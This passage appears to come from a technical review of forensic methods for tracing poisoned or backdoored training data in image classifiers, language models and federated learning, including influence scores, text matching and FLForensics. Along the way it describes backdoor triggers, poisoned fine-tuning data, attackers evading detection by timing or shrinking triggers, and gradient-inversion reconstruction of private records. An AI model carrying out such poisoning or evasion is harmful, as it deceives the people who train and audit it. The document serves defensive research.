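When the tool can no longer divide or discard anything, the remaining examples are the suspected poison.

The comparison in step 4 uses the loss, which is low when the model gives a label high probability. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small photographs, the average loss for the wrong label was initially 0.09, equivalent to a probability of roughly 91%. It fell to 0.02 (roughly 98%) when the model forgot a clean cluster and rose to 6.91 (roughly 0.1%) when it forgot a poisoned one. Forgetting clean data strengthens the backdoor slightly because the poison then makes up a larger share of the remaining data.

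Shan and colleagues tested nine combinations of attack and dataset, with 1,000 misclassified inputs for each. Precision, the share of flagged examples that were poisoned, was between 98.4% and 99.8%. Recall, the share of poisoned examples that the tool found, was between 96.8% and 99.9%. The tool took two minutes for 762 face photographs and three and a half hours for 2.6 million, on a single graphics card.

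Even such high precision leaves many clean examples wrongly flagged in a large dataset. In one experiment, a tenth of about 1.28 million images carried a yellow square as the trigger. With precision and recall both at 99.1%, the tool would flag roughly 1,150 clean images as poisoned. An investigator should therefore compare how many flagged examples each supplier delivered before blaming anyone.

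The tool should also work better than retraining when two suppliers deliver the same poison, because it groups examples by their effect on the model, regardless of source. Shan and colleagues tested a similar case. They planted two triggers for the same wrong label and put both into one input, and precision and recall stayed above 98.4%. They also tried to hide the poison by adding examples that filled the gap between poisoned and clean data. For a face-recognition model, adding 10,000 of these examples lowered precision from 99.8% to 94.1%, but also cut the attack's success rate from almost 100% to 21%.

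One round can also show whether poisoning caused the error. If the tool cannot clear either cluster, it attributes the error to another cause. In the test, it correctly classified every ordinary mistake and every input that an attacker had manipulated after training. An attacker might still craft an input that makes the tool implicate an innocent supplier. Shan and colleagues therefore want a person to confirm the result, and they want reliable provenance records to connect examples with suppliers.

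Their experiments covered image and malware classifiers. In the backdoor attacks on images, poisoned data made up 10% of the training data, far more than the 0.00016% that was enough to make a language model produce gibberish.

### Scoring single examples

Jia and colleagues calculate influence scores for clients, but an investigator who has all the data can calculate them for single examples. The definition behind them is again a leave-one-out test:

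influence of example i = loss without i − loss with i

Both losses are for the disputed answer, so a positive result means that training on the example made this answer more likely. To avoid 200,000 training runs, researchers approximate the result with two gradients, one for the training example and one for the disputed answer. If the two point the same way, learning from the example also moved the model towards the answer.

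A method called TracInCP does this for several versions of the model saved during training and adds up the results. Leaving out a constant, the formula is

score(i) = Σₜ ηₜ · (gᵢ,ₜ · hₜ)

Here t runs over the saved versions, and ηₜ is the size of the training steps at version t. The gradient of the example is gᵢ,ₜ and the gradient of the disputed answer is hₜ. The dot between them means multiplying them number by number and adding the products.

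*Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) explains why such scores often miss poison. Models tend to learn poisoned examples quickly and become very confident about them. The loss on these examples is then tiny, which makes their gradients small and their scores low. The paper's corrected version, GAS, divides each gradient by its magnitude so that only its direction affects the score.

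Suppose the disputed answer has the gradient (3, 4), a poisoned example has (0.03, 0.04) and a clean example has (5, 0). The poisoned example's gradient points in the same direction as the answer's, but its uncorrected score, the dot product of the two gradients, is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, while the clean example scores 15. Dividing each score by the lengths of both gradients gives 1 for the poisoned example and 0.6 for the clean one.

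The same thing happened in a deliberately easy experiment. Hammoudeh and Lowd trained a model on 10,000 photographs of frogs and airplanes, plus 150 handwritten zeros labelled "airplane". The model then classified every new zero as an airplane, which it could hardly have learned to do from the photographs. Before the correction, none of the four standard methods consistently ranked the zeros among the five most influential examples, but all four did afterwards.

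They then tested GAS on four published attacks, starting each time from a known target. It found nearly all the poison in a speech-recognition dataset and in a set of 67,349 sentences, only 50 of them poisoned. It found most of the poison in two attacks on image classifiers. Poison made up a much smaller share of the data in these attacks than the 10% in the yellow-square experiment, but the text model was small, with only 125 million parameters.

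GAS can also help find the attacker's target. Most answers depend a little on many training examples, but a successful attack makes a small group of examples unusually influential on one answer. Hammoudeh and Lowd calculate scores for a list of suspicious inputs and pick out those that such a group influences. This only works if the target is on the list, so it won't reveal a trigger that nobody has thought to try.

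### Matching text in language models

Finding which training data most influenced a language model's output is still "a fundamental open problem", according to *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026). Finding where the output's exact words appear in the training data is much easier. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a public tool that does this for the Allen Institute for AI's open models. The largest has 32 billion parameters and was trained on 4.6 trillion tokens from 3.2 billion documents.

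OLMoTrace shows the longest and most unusual passages that a model's answer shares with its training data. It finds them using an index that sorts every position in the training text alphabetically by the words that follow it, so a program can look up a phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. Checking an average answer of 458 tokens takes about 4.5 seconds on a server with 40 terabytes of storage and no graphics card.

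Liu and colleagues warn against treating these documents as causes of the answer. A model may have learned a common phrase from thousands of other pages, or put it together itself. Small changes can also hide the real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace did badly on longer pieces of code with renamed variables, because each new name interrupts the match. The matches may also miss the part of the answer that an investigator needs to explain. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on a 32-billion-parameter model's moral judgements. Of the tokens that matched training text, 86% were in the model's reasoning and about 1% were in its decision.

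Matching is still the obvious first step when the poison contains a fixed web address, as it did for the backdoored agents. But it would find nothing in the lists of numbers that passed on a preference for cats.

### From similar text to causes

Gradient methods look for influence directly, and they now work at large scale. Chang and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, searched all 160 billion tokens of pretraining data for an 8-billion-parameter model. They compressed the gradient of each of 365 million passages to about 65,000 numbers, which they could store and reuse for every query. They compared their method with BM25, a standard formula for ranking documents by the words they share with a query.

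BM25 was better at finding passages that stated a fact the model had produced, while the gradient method was better at finding passages that made the model more likely to produce it. Chang and colleagues measured this influence by training the finished model for one more step on a passage and checking whether the probability of the fact rose. Some of the influential passages never mentioned the fact and only reinforced a common name or a typical kind of answer.

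That check measures the effect of showing a model a passage again, but an investigator wants to know what would have happened if the model had never seen it. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue that an estimate of the effect of one kind of change does not justify conclusions about another. They cite an experiment on toxic language in a 160-million-parameter model. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest influence scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

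The scores in that experiment had failed to distinguish toxic passages from common function words and odd tokens in harmless text. When the researchers targeted small groups of tokens instead of whole documents, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level. The cause was in the data, but the list of suspicious documents did not identify it well. Retraining without the suspected data is still better evidence, if the company can afford it.

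Fine-tuning data is easier to search because there is less of it. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) estimated the influence of 3.8 million fine-tuning examples on a 70-billion-parameter model. It compresses the gradients it stores, so they take up to 20 times less space than with an earlier method. In a smaller test with 233,000 examples and 1,000 queries, LoRIF took seven seconds, while the earlier method took 211, nearly all of it spent loading gradients.

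### Tests with planted examples

A fast method is of little use if it ranks examples wrongly. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary chats and used various methods to rank them all. In a harder version, the harmless data included examples that resembled the unsafe ones, such as polite refusals of toxic requests. The table shows results for a model with 8 billion parameters, and for WildGuard, a separate model that reads each example and judges whether it is harmful. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one would score about 0.01 or less.

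| Method | Ordinary chats | With look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the model's internal representations | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS, a gradient method developed for language models | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Gradients compared by direction only | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| Gradients compared by direction and length | 0.371 | 0.234 |
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 |

As with GAS, ignoring the length of the gradients helped. The look-alikes still misled every method that worked from the model, but hardly affected WildGuard, a classifier. These results don't justify relying on a classifier alone, because the planted examples were openly unsafe, unlike the poisoned agent traces that almost every guardrail model missed.

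*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) tests a case where the harmful data does not resemble the harmful output. Earlier researchers had found that a model fine-tuned on insecure code may also start giving malicious advice on other subjects. Reddy and colleagues scored 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 similar examples of secure code by comparing their gradients with those of the bad advice. An insecure example outscored a secure one 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model and 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model, compared with the 50% expected if the gradients carried no information.

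The method is fast, processing 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight H100 graphics cards. With scores as noisy as Qwen's, an investigator could not conclude that any single example was poisoned, but averages over thousands of examples might still show that one supplier's data stands out. Reddy and colleagues didn't test this. Identifying the supplier would often be enough, because a company usually needs to know which supplier to question before it needs to know which line of code caused the damage.

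A trace can also identify which parts of a training example matter. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) presents a method that scores each token in a training document, which could point an investigator to the trigger phrase. Its test models had 7 to 8 billion parameters and backdoors that worked more than 99% of the time. A backdoor that works only occasionally, like the one that 2,500 poisoned documents produced in a coding agent, would give the investigator a weaker signal.

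### What an investigator needs

Tracing a cause with any of these methods depends on four things:

- **An observed failure.** The investigator needs at least one input and the wrong output it produced, or a list of inputs that is likely to include a target.
- **The exact data used.** This means every example in the form in which the model learned from it, after cleaning and filtering. An attacker who breaks into the server after the last check but before training leaves poison that an earlier copy of the data won't contain.
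- **A training record.** Retraining requires the original settings, and GAS also requires saved versions of the model. In the experiment with frogs and airplanes, standard methods that used only the final version did up to ten times worse than those that used several. To name a supplier, the investigator also needs a note of where each example came from.
- **Enough computing power.** One graphics card was enough for Poison Forensics, but few organisations could pretrain a large language model several times to confirm a suspicion.

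When training data comes from others, the first requirement investigators lose is access to the exact data. A buyer of a dataset made up of web links may no longer have the pages as they were during training. A buyer of a ready-made model may never have had its training data. In federated learning, the server cannot calculate a gradient for a single scan held by a hospital, and the closest thing it has may be the hospital's model update.

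## Can malicious participants in federated learning be traced when the server keeps their updates?

If the server keeps the model updates that hospitals send, an investigator can start from a wrong answer and identify the hospitals whose updates caused it. Jia and colleagues built the first tool for this, FLForensics. In their main experiments it correctly classified at least 95% of participants as malicious or honest, though only for small models and for attacks that somebody had already noticed.

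### Defences during training

Tracing would matter less if the server could reliably stop attackers during training. Jia and colleagues tested five defences meant to do this, published between 2018 and 2022. Four are robust aggregation rules, which replace plain averaging with a method meant to withstand malicious clients. Trim sorts the clients' values for each parameter, drops the highest and lowest, and averages the rest. Median takes the middle value for each parameter. FLTrust compares each update with one the server computes from its own small, clean dataset. FLAME groups similar updates and filters out suspicious ones. The fifth defence, FLDetector, predicts each client's update from earlier rounds and flags clients whose updates repeatedly differ from the predictions.

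The experiments tested the defences against three attacks, with 20% of the clients malicious. In the scaling attack, malicious clients train on extra copies of their own examples that carry a trigger and the attacker's label. They can also enlarge their updates, as hospital C did, but in most runs they left the size unchanged because this made them harder to detect. In the "a little is enough" (ALIE) attack, they use the same examples but calculate an update designed to get past defences. In the edge attack, they add unusual, mislabelled examples without a trigger, such as pictures that hardly resemble the rest of the data.

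The table shows attack success rates, in per cent, for the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small photographs of CIFAR-10.

| Dataset and attack | Plain averaging | Trim | Median | FLTrust | FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, scaling | 95.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| MNIST, ALIE | 94.4 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| MNIST, edge | 99.0 | 98.0 | 96.0 | 58.0 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10, scaling | 68.2 | 95.0 | 93.0 | 64.2 | 64.4 |
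| CIFAR-10, ALIE | 95.6 | 75.4 | 98.0 | 96.8 | 95.8 |
| CIFAR-10, edge | 17.4 | 33.7 | 35.2 | 5.6 | 8.7 |

Every rule stopped the two attacks that use a trigger on the digits, but on the photographs, Trim and Median made the scaling attack more successful than it was with plain averaging. Across all five datasets in the study, the attack success rate was below 15% in 24 of the 60 combinations of dataset, attack and rule, and above 50% in 28.

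The attackers probably did not cause three of those 28 failures. On a dataset of tweets to be classified as positive or negative, FLTrust produced a model with 49.4% accuracy with or without an attack. A model that labels every tweet negative would have about that accuracy, and would also give the attacker's chosen answer every time.

Against the scaling attack, FLDetector classified 96% of clients correctly on MNIST, 87% on Fashion-MNIST (a set of small pictures of clothes) and only 40% on CIFAR-10. Under the ALIE attack, it misclassified every client on all three datasets, flagging the 80 honest clients and clearing the 20 attackers. An operator who excluded the flagged clients would have continued training with only the attackers. FLDetector looks for inconsistency between rounds, and attackers who calculate their updates together may well look more consistent than honest clients. It also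 cannot detect a client that trains correctly on poisoned data, because that client computes its updates as the protocol requires.

Newer defences may do better. In *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026) test a defence that combines several signs of manipulation against six backdoor attacks, and report an average attack success rate of 1.51%. Their attacks and settings differ from those of Jia and colleagues, so the figures are not directly comparable.

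### Honest clients with unusual data

Most of these defences compare clients with one another, but honest clients also differ. If one of the twelve hospitals in the pneumonia network treats only children, its scans show smaller chests and its updates will differ from those of the other eleven. A rule that discards outliers would remove its updates, and the shared model would get worse at diagnosing children.

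Some of these mistakes are acceptable in a defence if the finished model still works, but not in an investigation that may end in an accusation. In *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025) criticise existing detectors for misclassifying many honest clients, but one version of their own method, SafeFL, has the same problem. In that version, the server tests each client's model on artificial data and flags every client whose loss isn't below the median. Because this rule flags about half the clients even when there are no attackers, being flagged isn't evidence against a hospital, though the rule may still protect the model.

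Tracing a specific wrong answer reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The investigator asks only who pushed the model towards the wrong label, so the children's hospital is no longer a suspect merely for being different. But the clinic that screens mostly healthy people is still a suspect.

### Deriving the influence score

FLForensics starts from one misclassified input and its wrong label. Let ℓ(w) be the loss on that input for the wrong label, given model parameters w. A successful attack lowers this loss during training, from ℓ(w₀) at the start to ℓ(w_R) after R rounds. The tool estimates how much each client contributed to the decrease.

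For a small change in the parameters, the change in the loss is roughly its slope multiplied by the size of the step. This is the first-order, or linear, approximation:

ℓ(wₜ₊₁) ≈ ℓ(wₜ) + ∇ℓ(wₜ) · (wₜ₊₁ − wₜ)

Here ∇ℓ(wₜ) is the gradient, which contains the slope for every parameter, and the dot is the dot product, as before. Summing over all rounds cancels the intermediate losses and leaves the total fall:

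ℓ(w₀) − ℓ(w_R) ≈ −Σₜ ∇ℓ(wₜ) · (wₜ₊₁ − wₜ)

The step from wₜ to wₜ₊₁ combines many clients' updates. To isolate client i, Jia and colleagues replace this step with the one the server would have taken if it had received only that client's update, gᵢ,ₜ, multiplied by the server's learning rate αₜ. The client's influence score is then

sᵢ = −Σₜ αₜ ∇ℓ(wₜ) · gᵢ,ₜ

The sum covers only the checkpoints in which the client took part. A positive score means the client's updates made the wrong answer more likely.

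The three hospitals in the earlier averaging example sent updates of +0.1, +0.2 and −0.5 for a single parameter in a single round. If the slope of the loss is 0.4 and the learning rate is 1, hospital A scores −0.4 × 0.1 = −0.04, B scores −0.08 and C scores +0.20, so only C pushed the model towards the wrong answer. One round is weak evidence, because C's honest update already pointed that way, but the tool adds up the scores from many rounds. In the experiments, Jia and colleagues also scaled every update to the same length so that a few very large ones could not dominate the total.

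The score is approximate because the linear formula becomes less accurate as the steps get larger, and because the sum omits any rounds without a checkpoint. With a checkpoint every ten rounds, it omits nine tenths of the training. The score is better suited to ranking clients than to measuring how much of the damage each one did.

### A second score and a threshold

FLForensics calculates a second score, s′ᵢ, to distinguish attackers from honest clients like the screening clinic. It uses the same formula and label, but with an ordinary input. This can be a genuine example of that label or, if the server has no data, an image of random pixels. The clinic's updates make the model more likely to answer "healthy" to almost anything, including random pixels, so both of its scores are high. An attacker's updates make the model give the label in response to the trigger, so its first score is high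 and its second is low. Clients with few examples of the label score low on both.

The tool then decides whom to flag:

1. It puts the two scores on comparable scales and groups clients with similar pairs, using a clustering method that doesn't need to know the number of groups in advance.
2. It keeps the groups whose average first score is positive. These are the suspects.
3. It adds up the second scores of all suspects and divides the total by the sum of their first scores. The result is the threshold.
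4. It calculates the same ratio for each suspect group and flags the group if its ratio is no higher than the threshold. It judges clients that fit into no group individually.

Suppose, in an invented example, that two clients are under suspicion and each represents a group of its own. The first scores (0.8, 0.1) and the second (0.5, 0.6). The threshold is

(0.1 + 0.6) / (0.8 + 0.5) = 0.7 / 1.3 ≈ 0.54

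The first client's ratio is 0.1/0.8 = 0.125, which is below the threshold, so the tool flags it. The second client's ratio is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, so the tool does not flag it.

Setting the threshold this way means at least one suspect group is always flagged, even if all of them are honest, because the threshold is a weighted average of the groups' own ratios and the lowest ratio can't be above the average. For example, if two honest suspects scored (0.5, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.4), the threshold would be 1.0/0.9 ≈ 1.11, and the second client, with a ratio of 1, would be wrongly flagged.

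Jia and colleagues offer a check that would prevent this. If every suspect group's ratio lies between 0.2 and 5, the wrong answer is probably an ordinary mistake, not the result of an attack. In their test, the check correctly classified 96% of 50 wrong answers caused by an attack and 98% of 50 ordinary mistakes. An investigator should run it before naming anyone. In the invented case, the two honest clients have ratios of 1.2 and 1, so the check would have stopped the accusation.

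The researchers also prove that attackers' scores follow the pattern the tool relies on. But the proof assumes much of what it concludes, because it takes as given that, in every stored round, a malicious update lowers the loss for the wrong answer at least as much as any honest update would. The researchers acknowledge that their assumptions may not hold in practice, so the experiments are the main evidence.

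### Results on five datasets

The experiments used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, the tweets and a collection of fruit photographs. There were 100 clients (40 for the fruit photographs), and 20% of them were malicious. For the image datasets, the researchers made the data uneven by giving each group of clients about half of the examples of one label. Training took 1,000 to 2,000 rounds, and the server stored every tenth round.

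With three attacks on five datasets, there were 15 tests. FLForensics classified every client correctly in 11 of them and made these mistakes in the others:

| Dataset and attack | Attackers missed | Honest clients flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, edge | 2 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 98% |
| Tweets, scaling | 0 of 20 | 2 of 80 | 98% |
| Tweets, edge | 0 of 20 | 3 of 80 | 97% |
| Fruit, edge | 1 of 8 | 1 of 32 | 95% |

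Without the second score, the tool flagged between 10% and 16% of the honest clients in 13 of the 15 tests. Versions of Poison Forensics and GAS adapted to clients also did worse than the full tool in most tests, even though Jia and colleagues let them use the clients' raw data.

FLForensics remained accurate when the researchers varied the conditions on CIFAR-10. When 40% of clients were malicious, it missed 5% of the malicious clients and flagged no honest ones. When the data was more uneven, it missed three of the 20 attackers. With ten check points instead of 150, it flagged three honest clients. It also worked after a robust aggregation rule had failed, although with FLAME and the edge attack it flagged eight honest clients. In a clean-label attack, where the poisoned examples keep their correct labels, it found every attacker but also flagged five honest clients.

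### Attackers who try to avoid detection

Jia and colleagues also tested attackers who change their behaviour in ways that might hide them. The table shows some of their results for the scaling attack on CIFAR-10, with 20 malicious and 80 honest clients.

| Change to the attack | Attack success rate | Attackers missed | Honest clients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Attack only in every fifth round | 73.0% | 0 | 0 |
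| Attack only in every tenth round | 11.6% | 0 | 10 |
| Attack in each round with 50% probability | 54.5% | 2 | 1 |
| Attack in each round with 20% probability | 20.0% | 7 | 1 |
| Put the trigger in a random place | 10.2% | 6 | 0 |
| Shrink the trigger to 2 × 2 pixels | 0.1% | 20 | 10 |

The researchers conclude that whatever hides attackers also weakens their attack. The results mostly support this, but a weak attack may be good enough. A fraudster who can send unlimited messages would be content if one in five got through, and at that success rate a third of the malicious clients escaped.

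In the last row, the attack hardly works, yet FLForensics still flags ten clients, all of them honest, as expected from a threshold that always flags someone. Such a case might never reach an investigator, because there would be almost no wrong answers to investigate, but someone could mistake an ordinary error for an attack.

These tests did not include an attacker who knows which rounds the server stores and behaves well in them. With a check point every ten rounds, this attacker could send malicious updates in the other nine. A server could make this harder by choosing the rounds at random and keeping the choice secret.

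### Conditions for a trace

FLForensics can explain a failure only after somebody has found it, and only if it came from a targeted attack. Jia and colleagues found that the tool did not work for untargeted attacks, where the disputed input is an ordinary one.

The server must also see each client's update separately and know which client sent it, which is rarely possible when the clients are phones that take part only once. The tool made no mistakes when Jia and colleagues had the server pick only 10% of the clients for each round, but in that test they stored every round so that each attacker would appear several times.

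It is unclear how well the method would work in a network of twelve hospitals. One malicious hospital would be 8% of the clients, and the researchers never tested less than 10% because they consider attacks by fewer clients ineffective. Their clustering settings also required at least seven members per group. For the fruit dataset, which had eight attackers among 40 clients, they had to enter every client's scores twice to make the clustering work. A single malicious hospital could only be an outlier, though an investigator could plot the twelve pairs of scores and inspect them by eye.

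Storage is the most obvious cost. For CIFAR-10, the check points took up 15.22 gigabytes. They held 150 × 100 = 15,000 updates, so each update was about one megabyte. A language model with a billion parameters, stored at two bytes per parameter, has updates of 2 gigabytes. With the same number of clients and check points, the server would need

100 × 150 × 2 GB = 30,000 GB = 30 TB

This figure is calculated, not measured, and leaves out the shared models, which add about 1%. A hospital network could afford to store 30 terabytes, but a model with 70 billion parameters would require 2,100 terabytes, which few organizations could justify keeping in case of an attack.

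The server could store less. Ten check points would need only 2 terabytes for the billion-parameter model, though the loss of accuracy may not be as modest as it was on CIFAR-10. In federated fine-tuning of language models, clients usually train and send only the small LoRA additions, according to *ProtegoFed* (2026). If these had 10 million parameters, 15,000 updates would take up 300 gigabytes. These experiments don't show whether FLForensics would work on such updates, because the largest it was tested on were only about 5.5 megabytes.

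Stored updates are also a privacy risk. Jia and colleagues assume that no attacker controls the server, but they acknowledge that someone who breaks in after training could access updates that the server would otherwise have deleted.

### Finding faulty clients without a known failure

*FedDebug* (Gill, Anwar and Gulzar, 2023) describes a tool that needs neither a misclassified input nor test data. It stores each client's model and reported figures, such as training loss, so a developer can step back through the rounds while training continues.

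To find a faulty client, FedDebug generates random images and keeps some on which at least five clients' models give the same answer. For each image, it records which neurons are active in each model. It then leaves out one client at a time and counts the neurons that are active in all the other clients' models. The client whose absence gives the highest count is the suspect.

FedDebug found the faulty client every time in 36 configurations with 10 to 50 clients. These faults were easy to find because the researchers had changed every label in that client's data. When they changed only 40% of the labels, FedDebug found the faulty client about 58% of the time with one type of neural network and 87.5% with another. With two to seven faulty clients, it found 90.3% of them on average, but only 50% to 80% in the hardest configurations, which had 50 clients and used the ResNet-50 network. Recording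 the data made training rounds about 1.2% longer.

The main weakness is again honest clients with unusual data. In these tests, clients had different amounts of data, but their mix of labels was not deliberately varied. When the same three researchers later tried FedDebug on clients with different mixes of labels, it found the faulty client only 32% of the time on average. On two collections of medical images, its accuracy was zero when the labels were most uneven. The researchers had also made the fault subtler by changing only one of the faulty client's labels, so uneven data may not explain the whole decline.

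FedDebug's accuracy also depends on its settings. The documentation for its version for Flower, a software framework for federated learning, includes a run with a poorly chosen threshold for when a neuron counts as active. In that run, the tool identified the faulty client in only three of ten tests and flagged an honest client in the other seven. Backdoors are a further problem for this approach because a random image is unlikely to contain the trigger. The researchers have adapted FedDebug for backdoors in a separate tool, FedDefender.

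The later tests come from *TraceFL* (Gill, Anwar and Gulzar, 2023), which presents a method for tracing a single answer. The method identifies the neurons that mattered most for the answer and calculates how much each client contributed to them. TraceFL found the client with the changed label 99.3% of the time and did nearly as well on correct answers. But for correct answers, the researchers counted a result as right if the named client held examples of the predicted label. That criterion makes sense for deciding whom to reward for good data. In the hospital case, however, TraceFL could name the screening clinic, and it has no second score to clear the clinic.

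### Federated language models

Fine-tuning a language model across many clients is harder to protect from malicious participants. An update may contain millions or billions of parameters, and honest updates vary a great deal, as *FedLNS* (2026) points out. According to *FedGraph* (2026), the best current backdoor attacks remain highly effective in this setting despite existing defences. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) proposes to identify malicious clients from their LoRA updates alone. All three papers present defences for use during training, so they don't start from a particular wrong answer given by the model.

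Gill, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *ProToken*, do start from one. Their method relies on the fact that federated averaging is linear. Inside a layer of the shared model, each neuron's output, before any further processing, is a weighted average of what the clients' own versions of that neuron would produce from the same input. ProToken therefore runs each client's version of selected late layers on the shared model's input. For every token in the answer, it calculates

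score(i) = Σ hᵢ · g

where hᵢ is the output of client i's version of a layer, g shows how strongly that layer's output affects the chosen token, and the sum covers the selected layers. Adding up the scores for all tokens gives a ranking of clients for the whole answer.

The researchers gave two of six clients examples that paired a trigger with a fixed refusal, then checked whether ProToken ranked one of these two first. It did so 98.62% of the time on average across four subjects and four models with 270 million to one billion parameters. With 55 clients, 25 of them poisoned, it was right 92% of the time for one model and 95% for another. Tracing an answer took less than two seconds in their speed tests.

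These are good results, but the task was easier than a real investigation. Picking a client at random would have been right a third of the time with six clients and 45% of the time with 55. Naming one guilty client may also leave others unidentified, and the method always ranks some client first, even if the model learned its answer before the federated training began. The method saves storage because it needs only the clients' models from the round under examination, but it can't rank a client that took no part in that round, even if that client planted the backdoor earlier.

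There may also be no malicious client to find. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) studied clients that follow all the rules but train on poisoned data from outside sources. Ten clients fine-tuned language models with 7 billion parameters to answer questions. When 10% of the training examples were poisoned and the poisoned examples were spread over all the clients, the attack success rate was between 93% and almost 100%. With only 2% poisoned, the success rate was still more than 70%.

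Two of the three defences in the study kept the attack's success rate close to zero when fewer than half of the clients had poisoned data. When most clients did, all three were largely ineffective because poisoned updates were then the norm.

The experiments also suggest that a server should store updates from earlier rounds, not only the last ones. The backdoor's effect on the updates rose quickly, peaked and then faded, as the gradients of poisoned examples do once a model has learned them. The peak came earlier when more clients had poisoned data. A server that kept only the last rounds might therefore store thousands of updates but little evidence of the attack.

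Jia and colleagues did not test FLForensics on such a case. An influence score measures an update's effect on the model, whatever the client intended, so the tool might well flag every hospital that had bought the poisoned data. The investigator would then have a list of honest organisations and need to find their common supplier.

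## What evidence is left when individual updates are hidden from the server?

FLForensics and similar tools need each hospital's update, but many networks hide those updates from the server. An investigator then has only the sum of all updates and perhaps a list of contributors. Several research groups have looked for ways to recover more without giving up the clients' privacy.

### Reconstructing data from an update

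A hospital's scans stay on its own computers, but an attacker can sometimes reconstruct them from the update the hospital calculates. In the usual method, called gradient inversion, the attacker starts with a random image and calculates the update it would have produced. The attacker then adjusts the image repeatedly until its update resembles the real one.

For some models, the server can recover a training record from an update by simple division. Suppose a patient record contains two numbers, an age of 60 and 3 earlier admissions, and a neuron in the model's first layer responds to it. The gradient for each of the neuron's two weights is the matching number from the record times some factor, and the gradient for its bias (a constant the neuron adds) is the factor alone. If the factor is 0.5, the server receives 30, 1.5 and 0.5, and dividing the first two by the third gives 60 and 3.

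This fails when the neuron responds to several records. If a second patient is 40 with one admission and has the same factor, the division gives 50 and 2, which describes neither patient. But a malicious server can choose the model's parameters so that some neurons separate the records. In *No More Guessing*, Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026) added a test that certifies when the server has isolated exactly one record, and they recovered exact records from large batches. Their attack assumes that clients load whatever model the server sends and return a gradient from a single training step.

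An honest but curious server, which follows the protocol and only studies what it receives, has a harder time reconstructing training data. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) tested modern image classifiers and object detectors and concluded that such a server is unlikely to reconstruct training images, even from an update based on a single image. They excluded servers that tamper with the model and attackers who have learned from similar data what the images should look like. They also left open whether the result applies to tables of patient data.

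That gap affected a pilot in Sweden, in which two health care providers used federated learning on tabular data to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish privacy regulator concluded that the providers' model weights might expose sensitive information, and the pilot was not extended. Valadi and colleagues point out that exaggerated fear and false reassurance both do harm, and that the regulator has since become more favourable to federated learning.

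Attacks are also spreading to new settings. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists attacks on large batches, on updates collected over several rounds and on language models. However, *SPEAR++* (2025), which presents its own attack, says the conditions that make such attacks a realistic threat are poorly understood. A hospital can't easily rule them out for its own model, so hiding the updates is a reasonable precaution. Official guidance also recommends combining federated learning with secure computation.

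### Secure aggregation by hand

Suppose three clients hold the updates 2, 5 and 20. Each pair agrees on a secret number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. Clients 1 and 2 agree on 7, clients 1 and 3 on 4, and clients 2 and 3 on 1.

| Client | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 2 | +7 +4 | 13 |
| **2** | 5 | −7 +1 | −1 |
| **3** | 20 | −4 −1 | 15 |
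| **Sum** | 27 | 0 | 27 |

The server adds up 13, −1 and 15 and gets 27, the correct sum, because each mask is added once and subtracted once. It cannot tell which client held the 20. With masks of 3, −10 and −3 for the same pairs, clients holding 20, 5 and 2 would have sent the same numbers. In practice the masks are random numbers from a very large range, so the messages fit any three updates that add up to 27. The protection depends on the other clients, because if clients 2 and 3 both told the server what they held, it could subtract their total of 25 from 27 and learn client 1's update.

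Calculating one client's influence score requires that client's update, so nobody can do it from the sum of the updates. The server can still calculate the total of all the scores. In the earlier example, the three hospitals scored −0.04, −0.08 and +0.20, and the summed update alone gives the total, +0.08. The total shows that this round pushed the model towards the wrong answer, but not which hospital was responsible. Stored sums could help an investigator work out when an attack happened, although an attack may not show up in the total if honest clients' updates push the model the other way.

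If different clients take part in each round, the server can also compare rounds with and without a given client. Quality Inference, an existing method, relies on this comparison. *Beyond Leave-One-Out* (Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues, 2026) points out that it doesn't help with twelve hospitals that join every round.

They also note that a client, unlike the server, can calculate what the model would have been without its own update. Client 3, for example, can subtract its 20 from 27. The network could ask every client to run this leave-one-out test and report the result, but a guilty client would lie. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues therefore propose a score that depends only on what the other clients report, so no client can directly change its own. The score was meant for sharing out rewards, and the researchers assume that clients may be selfish but not malicious. It also measures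 general performance, which a backdoor hardly affects.

### What noise does to a trace

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that leaving out one contributor would change the probability of any result only slightly. Developers usually achieve it by limiting the length of each update and adding random noise. To trace a result to a contributor, investigators look for the change that contributor caused, which the guarantee keeps small.

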